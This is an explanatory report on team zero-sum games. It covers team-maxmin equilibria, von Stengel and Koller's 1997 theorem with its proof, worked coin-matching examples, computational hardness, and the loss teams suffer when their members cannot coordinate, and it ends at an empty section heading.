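# Team-minimax equilibria: games between teams, and what their members can learn independently

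## Basic ideas: zero-sum games, teams and equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on everyone's choices. In a two-team zero-sum game, every member of one team receives some payoff u and every member of the other receives minus u, so whatever one side gains the other loses. In bridge, for example, partners win and lose together, but neither may tell the other what cards they hold. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) gives further examples, including competition between firms, machine-learning classifiers under attack, and groups of AI agents that learn by trial and error.

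Zero-sum games with one player on each side have had a satisfactory theory since 1928. Teams complicate it because their members want the same thing but may be unable to talk during play, in which case each has to choose alone. In team-minimax play, a team picks the plan whose worst case is best. The plans available to the team depend on whether its members can coordinate their random choices. A further difficulty arises when the team is not given a plan and each member has to learn its own part from experience.

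### Players, strategies and payoffs

A game has players, and each player has a finite list of actions. All players choose at the same time, without seeing one another's choices, and each player has a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of choices. Games with many moves also fit this form if each player chooses a complete plan at the outset, as Forgó (2004) explains in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*. In chess, a single action for White would then be a set of instructions covering every position in which White is to move.

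A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. A pure strategy is a mixed strategy that puts all its probability on one action. When players randomise, they care about their expected payoff, which is the average over everyone's random choices. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff while the others keep their strategies fixed. At least one best response is always pure, because the expected payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the expected payoffs of its actions.

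### Matching pennies, maxmin and minmax

In matching pennies, two players each turn a coin to heads or tails. The Matcher wins 1 from the Mismatcher if the coins match and loses 1 to the Mismatcher if they differ.

If the Matcher has to announce a pure strategy in advance, the Mismatcher turns the other side up and the Matcher gets −1. If the Mismatcher has to announce first, the Matcher copies the choice and gets +1. A player's maxmin value is the most they can guarantee when committing first, and their minmax value is what they get when the opponent has to commit first. Here the Matcher's maxmin value is −1 and their minmax value is +1. The maxmin value never exceeds the minmax value, because replying to a known choice is at least as good as choosing without knowing it.

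Suppose the players can randomise, with the Matcher playing heads with probability p and the Mismatcher with probability q. The Matcher's expected payoff is then (2p − 1)(2q − 1). Against a given p, the Mismatcher's best response leaves the Matcher with −|2p − 1|, which the Matcher maximises at p = 1/2, where it equals 0. Against a given q, the Matcher's best response earns |2q − 1|, which the Mismatcher minimises at q = 1/2, where it is also 0. With randomisation, the maxmin and minmax values therefore agree. The point p = q = 1/2 is a saddle point, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own probability.

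Forgó works out a less symmetrical case, a penalty kick in football. The entries are invented but plausible numbers of goals scored in ten attempts.

| | Keeper right | Keeper middle | Keeper left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick right | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Kick middle | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Kick left | 9 | 8 | 5 |

With pure strategies, the kicker can guarantee only 5 goals in ten kicks, while the keeper can guarantee conceding no more than 8. With mixed strategies, both guarantees are about 7.17 goals. Each player then goes left with probability 0.416, right with probability 0.416, and to the middle with probability 0.168.

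The French mathematician Émile Borel saw the importance of mixed strategies in such games and tried to prove that the two values always coincide. He failed, and came to doubt that they do. Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the theory of parlour games"), supplied the proof. For a two-player zero-sum game with payoff matrix A, in which the players choose probability vectors x and y, his minimax theorem states that

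max over x of min over y of xAy = min over y of max over x of xAy.

His theorem covers more than matrices. Suppose each side chooses a point from a simplex, which is the set of all probability distributions over a finite list, and the payoff f is continuous. The equality holds whenever f is quasiconcave in the maximising side's strategy and quasiconvex in the minimising side's. Quasiconcave means that if two strategies both earn at least c, then every average of the two also earns at least c. Quasiconvex means the same with "at most" in place of "at least". Ordinary two-player games with mixed strategies meet this condition because the payoff is linear in each player's probabilities. Games between teams whose members choose independently may not, as the example with two coins below shows.

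### Nash equilibrium

With more than two players, or with payoffs that do not sum to zero, there is no single value for the players to agree on, so game theorists need another notion of a solution. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) introduced what is now called a Nash equilibrium. It is a list of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, meaning that no player can gain by deviating alone.

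Nash proved that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium in mixed strategies. His argument, which takes less than a page, maps each list of strategies to the set of lists in which every player best-responds to it. That set is convex, because a mixture of best responses is a best response. Payoffs are continuous in the probabilities, so if a sequence of lists and a sequence of best responses to them both converge, the limit of the responses is a best response to the limit of the lists. A fixed-point theorem of Shizuo Kakutani then guarantees that some list belongs to its own set of responses, and that list is an equilibrium.

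Nash noted that in a two-player zero-sum game, the existence of an equilibrium is equivalent to the minimax theorem, and all equilibria give the players the same payoffs. In other games, payoffs can differ greatly between equilibria.

Much of the work on teams uses a looser version, the epsilon-approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than epsilon by deviating alone. Suppose the Matcher plays heads with probability 0.55 while the Mismatcher tosses a fair coin. The Mismatcher could earn 0.1 instead of 0 by always playing tails, and the Matcher has nothing to gain by deviating, so their strategies form a 0.1-approximate equilibrium. One practical reason to use the approximate version is that with three or more players, the probabilities in an exact equilibrium may be irrational numbers, which a computer cannot write out in full.

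### Teams, and two ways to randomise

A team is a group of players who share one payoff function. The economist Jacob Marschak (1955) introduced it in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* as "a particularly simple form of organization". Ho and Sun (1974) later studied games between two opposing teams in *Value of information in two-team zero-sum problems*. They solved two special cases to show that communication within a team may not be worthwhile, and that decision makers need not always want extra information.

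Team games are finite games, so Nash's theorem guarantees that they have an equilibrium. But a Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from one player deviating alone, which is a weak requirement for a team. Suppose two teammates with no opponent each choose heads or tails. Each receives 3 if both choose tails, 1 if both choose heads, and 0 otherwise. Both choosing heads is a Nash equilibrium, since switching alone lowers the payoff from 1 to 0. Both choosing tails is another, with a payoff of 3. In a third, each plays heads with probability 3/4, and the expected payoff is only 3/4.

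A team faces a second limit when it needs to be unpredictable. Suppose two teammates want their coins to show both heads half the time and both tails the other half. If they mix independently, each randomising alone, their coins show heads with probabilities p and q. The first then shows heads and the second tails with probability p(1 − q), which must be 0, so p = 0 or q = 1. But the coins never both show heads if p = 0, and never both show tails if q = 1, so no choice of p and q works. The team can succeed by mixing jointly, with both members copying the toss of one shared coin.

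Geometrically, the set of independent profiles is not convex, where a convex set is one that contains every average of its own points. "Both always heads" is an independent profile and so is "both always tails", yet the half-and-half average of the two is the distribution that the teammates have just failed to produce. Independent mixing always satisfies the equation

P(both heads) × P(both tails) = P(heads, tails) × P(tails, heads),

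which describes a curved surface inside the set of all distributions over the four outcomes. The desired distribution has 1/4 on the left and 0 on the right.

Von Neumann's condition can fail when teammates mix independently. Suppose two teammates earn 1 if their coins match and 0 otherwise. If they play heads with probabilities p and q, their expected payoff is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Both p = q = 1 and p = q = 0 earn 1, but their average, p = q = 1/2, earns only 1/2, so the payoff is not quasiconcave. Under joint mixing, the team chooses any distribution over the four outcomes and the payoff is linear in that distribution, so the theorem applies as though the team were one player. However, joint distributions can be much larger. Ten teammates with two actions each must assign probabilities to 1,024 joint actions, compared with ten probabilities if they mix independently.

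In what this report calls the three-pennies game, two teammates and an adversary each pick heads or tails, and the team wins 1 if all three match and 0 otherwise. If the teammates both copy one fair coin hidden from the adversary, they win half the time whatever the adversary does. If they toss separate fair coins, they win a quarter of the time. Farina (2021) proves in *Correlated strategies and team coordination* that 1/4 is the most that independent mixing can guarantee, and this is the team's payoff in the team-maxmin equilibrium. If the adversary has to commit to a strategy first, the teammates can both play the side the adversary is more likely to pick and win at least half the time, even without a shared coin. The duality gap is the difference between what independently mixing teammates can guarantee when the adversary commits first and when they do, here 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.

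Teammates can mix jointly without meeting just before play. In Farina's illustration, they meet before the game, write several plans that each cover both players, seal each plan in an envelope, and draw one envelope at random just before play. If they have agreed on a shared signal such as a clock, they can instead each feed it into the same random number generator and arrive at the same envelope. The signal must stay secret, because an adversary in the three-pennies game who knew which envelope the team had drawn would turn the other side up and never lose. Kartik, Nayyar and Mitra (2022), in *Common Information Belief based Dynamic Programs for Stochastic Zero-sum Games*, accordingly separate randomness private to one player from randomness that a whole team sees and its opponents do not.

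### A team without an opponent: potential games

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced potential games in 1996. A game is an exact potential game if there is one function Φ of all players' actions such that, whenever a single player switches action, the change in that player's payoff equals the change in Φ. Φ therefore captures every player's incentive to switch, even if their payoffs differ. The simplest case is a team with no opponent, where Φ is the shared payoff.

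Players who act separately will reach a pure Nash equilibrium in a finite potential game if they take turns, each switching actions only when that raises their own payoff. Every switch raises Φ and there are finitely many action profiles, so the switching must stop, and it stops only when no player can gain by switching alone. The equilibrium may be a poor one. For example, the two teammates with payoffs 1 and 3 stay at both heads if they start there.

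Anagnostides and colleagues point out that team zero-sum games generalise both two-player zero-sum games and potential games. With one member on each side, the minimax theorem holds. With no opponents, there is a potential function that rises whenever a player improves their payoff. When a team of several members faces opponents, one team's improvements raise u and the other's lower it, so u no longer works as a potential. The minimax theorem can also fail, because teammates randomise independently.

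### What it means to learn independently

Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists but leaves open how players would find one. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) shows that the process Nash used in his proof fails to converge to an equilibrium. This is a special case of the paper's impossibility result, which covers all dynamics that meet a minimal set of requirements. Convergence therefore has to depend on the structure of particular games.

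Independent updates are learning rules in which each agent changes its own strategy based on what it observes, with no central controller. These rules differ widely in how much an agent observes. *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013) defines a rule as uncoupled if a player uses only their own payoff function and everyone's past play. Tim Roughgarden's lectures, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), use the word in the same sense. The survey *The Confluence of Networks, Games and Learning* (2021), however, counts learning as coupled if a player's feedback depends on the opponents' actions or payoffs.

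Other rules use the player's payoff vector, which lists the expected payoff of each of the player's actions against the others' current strategies. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) takes this approach. The vector is also the gradient of the player's expected payoff with respect to their own probabilities, so papers on gradient learning use the same information. If the Mismatcher plays heads with probability 0.7, the Matcher's vector is 0.4 for heads and −0.4 for tails, and a gradient rule shifts probability towards heads.

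With the least information, an agent knows only its own past actions and the payoffs it received. Game theorists call learning rules that use only this information completely uncoupled, radically uncoupled or payoff-based. The Matcher would see only which side of the coin they played in each round and whether they got +1 or −1. Even so, *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) cites earlier proofs that some completely uncoupled algorithms can converge to the actions with the highest total payoff.

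*Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) explains how an agent can learn from so little information. The agent estimates the payoff of each of its actions, and after each round it corrects the estimate for the action it just played. These payoffs are fixed if the opponent keeps to one strategy, but when every player is learning, they change while the agent estimates them, partly because its own teammates are changing their strategies.

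Players in a zero-sum game don't need to be told each other's payoffs. *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* (2025) points out that two players' payoffs differ only in sign, so whoever knows one knows the other. The same holds for two teams, because a member who knows u and who is on which side knows everybody's payoffs. However, team members who learn separately lack a way to coordinate their actions.

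Two players in a zero-sum game can approach a Nash equilibrium by learning independently. A player's regret is the amount by which the best single action in hindsight would have beaten what the player earned. If the two players have a combined regret of R after T rounds, and each averages their own strategies over those rounds, the two averages form an (R/T)-approximate Nash equilibrium. The averages therefore approach equilibrium under any pair of learning rules whose regret grows more slowly than T, and neither player needs to know which rule the other uses. The proof depends on the payoff being linear in each side's strategy.

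That linearity does not hold for a team whose members average their play separately. Suppose two teammates both play heads in odd rounds and tails in even rounds. Their coins always match, and over the whole run they show two heads half the time and two tails half the time. Independent mixing cannot produce this distribution in any single round. Each member's average play is a fair coin, and two independent fair coins match only half the time.

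## One team against one opponent: the team-maxmin equilibrium (1997)

Teammates who must randomise separately can still agree beforehand on the strategy each will use. For a team facing a single adversary, von Stengel and Koller (1997) proved in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* that the plan with the highest guaranteed payoff for the team is always part of a Nash equilibrium, and that no Nash equilibrium gives the team a higher payoff.

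### The setting and the definition

The game has n team members and one adversary, each with finitely many actions. All members receive the same payoff u, which the adversary tries to minimize. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) makes explicit that the members may talk before play but not during it. They therefore cannot correlate their random choices, and a member who departs from the agreed plan does so alone.

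*Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games* (Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals, 2026) mentions such teams in games whose rules forbid communication, in security work where it is impractical, and in large organisations where it costs too much. Companies were the original motivation, according to *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries* (Hollender, Maystre and Nagarajan, 2024).

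Let s = (s₁, …, sₙ) be the members' independent mixed strategies and let t be the adversary's mixed strategy. The guarantee of s is the lowest value of u(s, t) over all t, which is what the team gets when the adversary replies as damagingly as possible. A team-maxmin profile is a profile s̄ with the highest guarantee:

min over t of u(s̄, t) = max over s of min over t of u(s, t).

This highest guarantee is the team-maxmin value, v. A team-maxmin equilibrium (TME) is a Nash equilibrium (s̄, t̄) in which s̄ is a team-maxmin profile. The team can guarantee v even if the adversary learns every member's probabilities, provided that the adversary does not see the outcomes of the random draws. In some papers, the team minimises a cost instead of maximising a payoff. Maddila and colleagues, for instance, call the same solution a team-minmax equilibrium.

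To find a team-maxmin profile, one can look for the largest number v such that some team profile gives an expected payoff of at least v against each of the adversary's actions. Checking single actions is enough, because the adversary always has a pure best response. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2017) write the problem this way in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*. The expected payoffs contain products of the members' probabilities, so the problem is neither linear nor convex, and finding a TME is hard in large games.

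### The theorem and its corollary

Von Stengel and Koller's theorem has two parts. A team-maxmin profile always exists, and every team-maxmin profile is part of a Nash equilibrium.

The second part is not obvious, because a team that plans for the worst case ignores whether its own members would rather do something else. The adversary may have several equally damaging replies to s̄, and against some of them a member could earn more by switching. The theorem guarantees that against at least one of those replies, no member can gain by switching.

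As a corollary, the TMEs are exactly the Nash equilibria with the highest team payoff. In any Nash equilibrium (s\*, t\*), the adversary plays a best response, so the team's payoff equals the guarantee of s\*, which is at most v. If the payoff equals v, then s\* is a team-maxmin profile and the equilibrium is a TME.

All TMEs of a game therefore have the same value, which is not true of its Nash equilibria in general. Basilico and colleagues add that the TME is unique except in degenerate games. They consider this useful in security applications because it lets a defender forecast what the attacker will do. The forecast depends on the attacker expecting the defenders to play their team-maxmin profile, since the game may have other Nash equilibria that are worse for the defenders.

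### The three-pennies game in full

Suppose the teammates show heads with probabilities x and y, and the adversary with probability z. The team wins when all three coins match, so its expected payoff is

u = xyz + (1 − x)(1 − y)(1 − z).

The team wins with probability xy against an adversary who always shows heads and (1 − x)(1 − y) against one who always shows tails, so its guaranteed probability of winning is min{xy, (1 − x)(1 − y)}.

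The product of these two numbers is x(1 − x) × y(1 − y). Neither x(1 − x) nor y(1 − y) can exceed 1/4, so the product is at most 1/16 and the smaller of the two numbers is at most 1/4. The team reaches 1/4 only at x = y = 1/2, so the only team-maxmin profile is for both members to flip fair coins.

If both teammates toss fair coins, the team wins with probability 1/4 whatever z is, so every z is a best response for the adversary. But only one value of z leaves neither teammate able to gain by deviating. When one teammate tosses a fair coin, the team wins with probability z/2 if the other shows heads and (1 − z)/2 if the other shows tails. At z = 0.6, for example, a teammate who always showed heads would raise the team's chance of winning from 25% to 30%. The two probabilities are equal only at z = 1/2, so in equilibrium the adversary must toss a fair coin too.

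Neither teammate can gain by changing strategy alone. If one always shows heads, the team still wins only when the other teammate's coin and the adversary's coin both come up heads, which happens a quarter of the time. But if both teammates switched to heads together, they would win whenever the adversary's coin came up heads, which is half the time.

The game also has bad equilibria. In one, both teammates always show heads and the adversary always shows tails, so the team never wins and the adversary cannot do better. A teammate who switches to tails alone no longer matches the other teammate, so the team still never wins. This Nash equilibrium is worth 0, although the teammates would win every time if they both switched. The same is true when both teammates show tails and the adversary shows heads.

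There are no others. A teammate wants to move towards heads exactly when the other teammate's and the adversary's probabilities of heads add up to more than 1. The adversary wants to move towards tails exactly when x + y exceeds 1. Working through the cases leaves these three equilibria:

| Teammates | Adversary | Team's payoff | Best the team can do if one teammate switches | Best the team can do if both switch |
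|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fair coins | Fair coin | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Both heads | Tails | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both tails | Heads | 0 | 0 | 1 |

By the corollary, the TME is the Nash equilibrium with the highest payoff for the team. Basilico and colleagues prove that the worst Nash equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse for the team than the TME, even with two teammates, two actions per player and payoffs of only 0 and 1. The three-pennies game is this size, and its worst equilibrium gives the team a payoff of 0.

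### How the proof works

A team-maxmin profile exists. For each action of the adversary, the team's expected payoff varies continuously with the members' probabilities. The guarantee is the smallest of these finitely many payoffs, so it is continuous too. The set of independent profiles is compact (closed and bounded), so the guarantee attains its maximum on it.

The remaining task is to find a strategy for the adversary. Von Neumann's theorem does not apply directly, because u contains products of the members' probabilities. The proof gets round this by letting only one member deviate at a time. Take a team-maxmin profile s̄. For each member i, consider the payoff when i plays some strategy sᵢ while everyone else on the team stays at s̄, and add up these payoffs:

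S(s, t) = u(s₁, s̄₋₁, t) + … + u(sₙ, s̄₋ₙ, t).

Here s̄₋ᵢ stands for the strategies in s̄ of everyone except member i. Each term contains only one changed strategy, so S is linear in the team's choice. In the three-pennies game, where s̄ is two fair coins,

S = ½[xz + (1 − x)(1 − z)] + ½[yz + (1 − y)(1 − z)].

The product xy no longer appears, which leaves two separate coin-matching games, one for each teammate. The adversary has to play both games with the same coin.

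If no member deviates, S equals n × u(s̄, t), and the opponent's most damaging reply brings it down to nv. The proof next shows that the team can guarantee no more than nv in this summed game. Suppose some profile ŝ guaranteed nv + δ with δ > 0. Let each member independently play the old strategy with probability 1 − ε and the new one with probability ε. With two members and ε = 0.01, both use the old strategy 98.01% of the time, exactly one uses the new strategy 1.98% of the time, and both use it only 0.01% of the time. For small ε, nearly all of the change in payoff comes from single deviations, and S is the sum of the payoffs from those deviations.

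In symbols, the team's payoff against any t is at least

(1 − nε) u(s̄, t) + ε S(ŝ, t) − Cε²,

where C depends on the game but not on t or ε. The first term is at least (1 − nε)v and the second is at least ε(nv + δ), so the whole is at least v + εδ − Cε². Once ε is smaller than δ/C, this exceeds v. The members would then have an independent profile with a guarantee above v, which is impossible because v is the highest guarantee there is. So s̄ is optimal in the summed game.

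Since S is linear on both sides, the minimax theorem holds for it, and the adversary has a minmax strategy t̄ that forms a saddle point with s̄. The team cannot raise S against t̄. If only member i changes strategy, only one term of S changes, so that member cannot raise u. The adversary cannot lower S(s̄, t), which is n times u(s̄, t), so t̄ is a best response to s̄. Therefore (s̄, t̄) is a Nash equilibrium.

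Von Stengel and Koller obtained t̄ from linear programming duality. The team's problem in the summed game is a linear program, meaning it maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. Every linear program has a dual with the same optimal value, and here the dual is the adversary's problem. Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2023) write out this dual for a team that minimises in *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games*. For a team that maximises, the adversary chooses its own probabilities and a number wᵢ for each member. It minimises the sum of the wᵢ while ensuring that no action earns member i more than wᵢ when the teammates stay at s̄.

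By duality the smallest possible sum is nv. Each wᵢ must be at least v, because member i earns at least v by staying at s̄. So every wᵢ equals v, and no member can earn more than v by deviating. In the three-pennies game, each wᵢ must be at least z/2 and at least (1 − z)/2. The smallest values that satisfy both are w₁ = w₂ = 1/4, at z = 1/2. Once the team-maxmin profile is known, this program is easy to solve, since it has only one variable for each adversary action and one for each member.

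The contradiction in the proof uses only small steps away from s̄, so the argument also works for some profiles that are not team-maxmin. Anagnostides and colleagues show that s̄ need only be stationary, which roughly means that no small step raises the guarantee at a rate proportional to the step's size. Approximately stationary profiles extend to approximate Nash equilibria in the same way.

Both teammates always showing heads is such a profile. If each instead shows tails with probability ε, the team's guarantee rises from 0 to only ε², because both coins must show tails to beat an adversary who shows tails. The linear program then gives z = 0 and yields the equilibrium worth nothing to the team. The method turns a stationary profile into an equilibrium with little computation, but that equilibrium can be a poor one.

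### Infinite games and several adversaries

Linear programming needs finitely many actions. Iimura extends the theorem to games in which players choose from a continuous range, as firms do when they set prices, and suggests industrial organisation as an application. Each player's strategy set must be compact and convex, and the payoff must be bounded, concave in each team member's own strategy, and convex in the adversary's.

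The payoff needs only to be upper semicontinuous on the team's side, not fully continuous. This means that its value at a point is never below the limit of its values at points approaching it, which ensures that a maximum exists. On the adversary's side, Iimura assumes the reverse condition, lower semicontinuity.

Iimura's proof follows the original with two changes. First, the payoff after a small step is no longer an exact polynomial in ε, but concavity in each member's strategy still gives a lower bound of the same form, which is enough for the contradiction. Second, Iimura replaces linear programming duality with Maurice Sion's 1958 minimax theorem. This theorem requires only that the payoff be quasiconcave and upper semicontinuous on the maximising side, and quasiconvex and lower semicontinuous on the minimising side. It also covers compact convex sets far more general than lists of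 probabilities. Neither proof uses a fixed-point theorem, so both establish that these games have an equilibrium without relying on Nash's result.

The extension may not hold for payoffs that are merely quasiconcave in each member's strategy. Sion's theorem needs only quasiconcavity, but a sum of quasiconcave functions may not be quasiconcave, so the theorem may not apply to S. It still applies to each member separately and gives the adversary a minmax strategy against that member. Iimura leaves open whether a single strategy can always be minmax against all members at once.

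When players can randomise, even over infinitely many actions, the payoff need not be concave or convex, because expected payoffs are linear in each player's own probabilities. A mixed-strategy TME then exists whenever the action sets are compact and the payoff is bounded and semicontinuous as before. Von Stengel and Koller's finite games are a special case.

Hollender and colleagues note that the theorem also holds against several adversaries who do not interact with one another, in games whose payoffs are sums of two-player interactions. It can fail when the opponents are themselves a team whose members mix independently.

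### The adversary's strategy and the word "equilibrium"

In a two-player zero-sum game that has an equilibrium, the equilibria are exactly the pairs of a maxmin strategy and a minmax strategy. So combining one player's strategy from one equilibrium with the opponent's strategy from another also gives an equilibrium. The three-pennies game lacks this property. If the teammates show heads, as in one of its equilibria, and the adversary also shows heads, as in another, the team wins every time, so the combination is not an equilibrium.

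The adversary's strategy in a TME need not be a minmax strategy. It is one in the three-pennies game, where a fair coin is also the adversary's best choice when committing first, but the team's maxmin and minmax values still differ by the duality gap of 1/4.

A small change to the game makes the strategies differ as well. Suppose three heads pay the team 4, while three tails still pay 1. The team's guarantee becomes min{4xy, (1 − x)(1 − y)}. For a given product xy, the second term is largest when x = y, so the best profile solves 4x² = (1 − x)², which gives x = y = 1/3 and a value of 4/9. If the adversary plays heads with probability z, a teammate whose partner plays 1/3 earns 4z/3 from heads and 2(1 − z)/3 from tails. These are equal at z = 1/3, the adversary's equilibrium strategy.

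An adversary who wanted protection against every team profile would instead choose z = 1/5. The team's best reply to a known z is either both heads, worth 4z, or both tails, worth 1 − z, and the larger of these is smallest when both equal 4/5.

| Adversary's probability of heads | Team's payoff at x = y = 1/3 | Best payoff if one teammate switches | Best payoff if both switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (equilibrium strategy) | 4/9 | 4/9 | 4/3 |
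| 1/5 (minmax strategy) | 4/9 | 8/15 | 4/5 |

The equilibrium strategy holds the team to 4/9 as long as at most one teammate deviates, but it concedes 4/3 if both switch to heads. The minmax strategy limits the team to 4/5 whatever the teammates do, but each teammate would then gain by switching alone to tails, so it cannot be part of an equilibrium with this team profile. If three heads paid 2 instead of 4, the teammates would each have to play heads with the irrational probability √2 − 1. Basilico and colleagues report that two teammates and three distinct payoff values, as in this game, are enough to produce an irrational TME.

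According to Iimura, von Stengel and Koller stressed that the adversary's equilibrium strategy is vulnerable when several team members deviate at once. Farina advises care with the word "equilibrium" because the minimax theorem fails for teams that mix independently. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models each team as a single coordinator who chooses for all its members. In that game, a team-maxmin profile is generally not part of an equilibrium, since the coordinator can change every member's strategy together.

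The reply is that no such coordinator exists during play. Teammates who cannot talk can only deviate individually, and the 1997 theorem rules out gains from individual deviations. Carminati and colleagues accept that, against one adversary, TMEs are equilibria in this sense. Iimura also allows only individual deviations, and recovers a form of the minimax theorem. If the team may use only profiles that differ from s̄ in at most one member's strategy, its maxmin and minmax values are equal, and the adversary's equilibrium strategy is a minmax strategy. In the modified game both values are 4/9.

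This reply is convincing for the moment of play but weaker for the planning stage, when the members can talk. In the three-pennies game, two teammates could agree beforehand to both show heads, and against an adversary who tosses a fair coin they would win half the time instead of a quarter. But an adversary who foresaw the plan would show tails, and the team would never win. The case for the TME therefore rests partly on caution, because the adversary may work out the team's plan.

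Requiring more stability than this would leave some games without any equilibrium for teams that mix independently. In the three-pennies game, two teammates who switch together can win at least half the time against any fixed adversary strategy, but an adversary who best-responds to independent strategies never concedes more than 1/4. So in every independent profile, either the team can gain by switching jointly or the adversary can gain by switching alone. Teammates who share a secret random signal can avoid this problem. Their solution is the team-maxmin equilibrium with correlation (TMECor), which has a value of 1/2 in the three-pennies game.

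## What a team loses when its members cannot coordinate (2008–2023)

A secret shared coin doubles what two teammates can guarantee in the three-pennies game, from 1/4 to 1/2. In larger games the gap can be far wider. When teammates mix independently, their best plan is also computationally hard to find, even for a team of two.

### Why the best independent plan is hard to find

Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007), in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*, studied this problem through repeated games, where players can sustain an agreement by threatening to punish whoever breaks it. In a three-player game, the harshest punishment is the lowest payoff that two players can force on the third while randomizing independently. The two punishers act as a team against one adversary, and their harshest punishment is a team-maxmin profile.

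Computing the value of this threat is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that most computer scientists believe have none. The proof uses one of those problems, three-colouring, which is to decide whether each of a network's n nodes can be painted red, green or blue so that no link joins two nodes of the same colour.

Borgs and colleagues turn the network into a game. Each of two teammates names a node and a colour. The adversary picks one teammate, guesses which node that teammate named, and wins if the guess is right. The adversary also wins if the teammates give one node two colours or give two linked nodes the same colour.

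If the network has a valid colouring, the teammates can memorise it and each name a random node with its colour. They then never contradict each other, and the adversary wins with probability 1/n. If there is no valid colouring, either one teammate favours some node, which makes it easier to guess, or both spread their choices over all the nodes and contradict each other with probability at least 4/(9n²). In both cases the adversary wins with probability at least 1/n + 1/(3n²). Computing the value of the game precisely enough to detect this difference would therefore show whether the network has a valid colouring.

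If the teammates instead share a secret signal, they can draw one random node together and both call it red. They then never contradict each other on any network, and the adversary wins with probability exactly 1/n. Whether the network can be coloured no longer matters, so all of the difficulty came from independent mixing.

The gap in this proof is small, which leaves open whether a rougher answer is easier to compute. *Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values* (Hansen, Hansen and colleagues, 2008) showed that the problem stays NP-hard with a permitted error of 1/n^ε, for any constant ε > 0, where n is now the number of actions per player. The paper's proof copies every action many times, which enlarges the game without changing its value.

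Hansen and colleagues also found a method that works for a fixed error. Each teammate considers only strategies that pick evenly from a short list of about ln n/(2ε²) actions, with repeats allowed, and the method tries every pair of lists. Short lists are good enough because once one teammate's strategy is fixed, the rest is a two-player zero-sum game, where a list of this length is known to come within ε of the best. Replacing the teammates' strategies one after the other worsens the team's result by at most 2ε. The running time grows like n raised to a multiple of log n, which is more than any polynomial but much less than an exponential. They left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can reach a fixed error such as 0.01.

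The problem is easier when the adversary has few actions. If the adversary has k actions, each teammate also needs at most k, and the running time is polynomial when k and the number of players are fixed.

Exact answers are harder still. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) lists Hansen's 2019 result that deciding whether a three-player minmax value is at most 0 is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The latter problem defines a complexity class that contains NP and may be larger.

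### The price of mixing independently

Basilico and colleagues, whose result on bad Nash equilibria came up earlier, also measured how far the TME falls short of joint mixing. They define the Price of Uncorrelation as the team's value under joint mixing divided by its value in the TME, for games with payoffs between 0 and 1. With n players, counting the adversary, and m actions each, they proved that

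Price of Uncorrelation ≤ m^(n−2).

The three-pennies game generalises to a family that reaches this bound. Each of n players, including the adversary, picks one of m actions, and the team wins 1 if all the choices match. Teammates who can randomise jointly all play the same random action and win with probability 1/m. If they must randomise independently, their best strategy is for each to choose uniformly, which wins with probability 1/m^(n−1). The ratio between these probabilities is 2 for three pennies. With four teammates and ten actions, the team's chance falls from one in ten to one in ten thousand. These games also have Nash equilibria worth 0 to the team, so they show both kinds of loss.

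The proof that the loss is never greater shows how to turn a joint strategy into an independent one. The first member plays each action with the same probability as in the joint strategy. Every other member chooses uniformly at random among the actions that the joint strategy sometimes assigns them. Suppose the joint strategy chooses some combination of actions with probability q. The first member plays their part of it with probability at least q, and each of the other n − 2 members plays theirs with probability at least 1/m. The combination therefore occurs with probability at least q/m^(n−2). Since no payoff is negative, the team's guaranteed payoff shrinks by at most a factor of m^(n−2).

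The ratio has a weakness because it depends on where the payoff scale starts. If the three-pennies game paid 1 for a win and 1/2 for a loss, the teammates would play as before, but the two values would be 3/4 and 5/8, a ratio of 1.2.

Basilico and colleagues tested four algorithms on games with random payoffs and three to five players, with an hour allowed per game.

- BARON, a general-purpose solver for non-linear problems, gave the best answers. With three players it usually found the exact TME for up to 15 actions each. For up to 130 actions it found strategies worth at least 70% of its own upper limit on the value. Larger games exhausted the memory.
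- Iterated linear programming improves one member's strategy at a time while the others stay fixed. It handled every game and came very close to BARON with three players.
- The recipe from the proof also handled every game, and reached more than 80% of BARON's value with three players.
- The short-list search of Hansen and colleagues was impractical. Three players with ten actions and an error of 0.1 would need more than 2⁸⁷ steps.

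Iterated linear programming can fail completely from a bad start. In the three-pennies game, if both teammates begin with heads, neither can raise the team's guarantee above 0 by changing strategy alone, so the procedure stops there.

The measured Price of Uncorrelation was small, settling at about 1.15 in three-player games with many actions and staying close to 1 even with five players. If anything, these figures overstate the loss, since Basilico and colleagues divided by the value of the best strategy BARON found, which may be below the true TME value. But random payoffs are a mild test, because a team with many fairly good combinations of actions has little need to be unpredictable, whereas the worst cases have payoffs of 0 almost everywhere. In games of price competition between firms, which have more structure, the loss appeared to grow with the number of actions.

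### Silence, a plan beforehand, or talk during play

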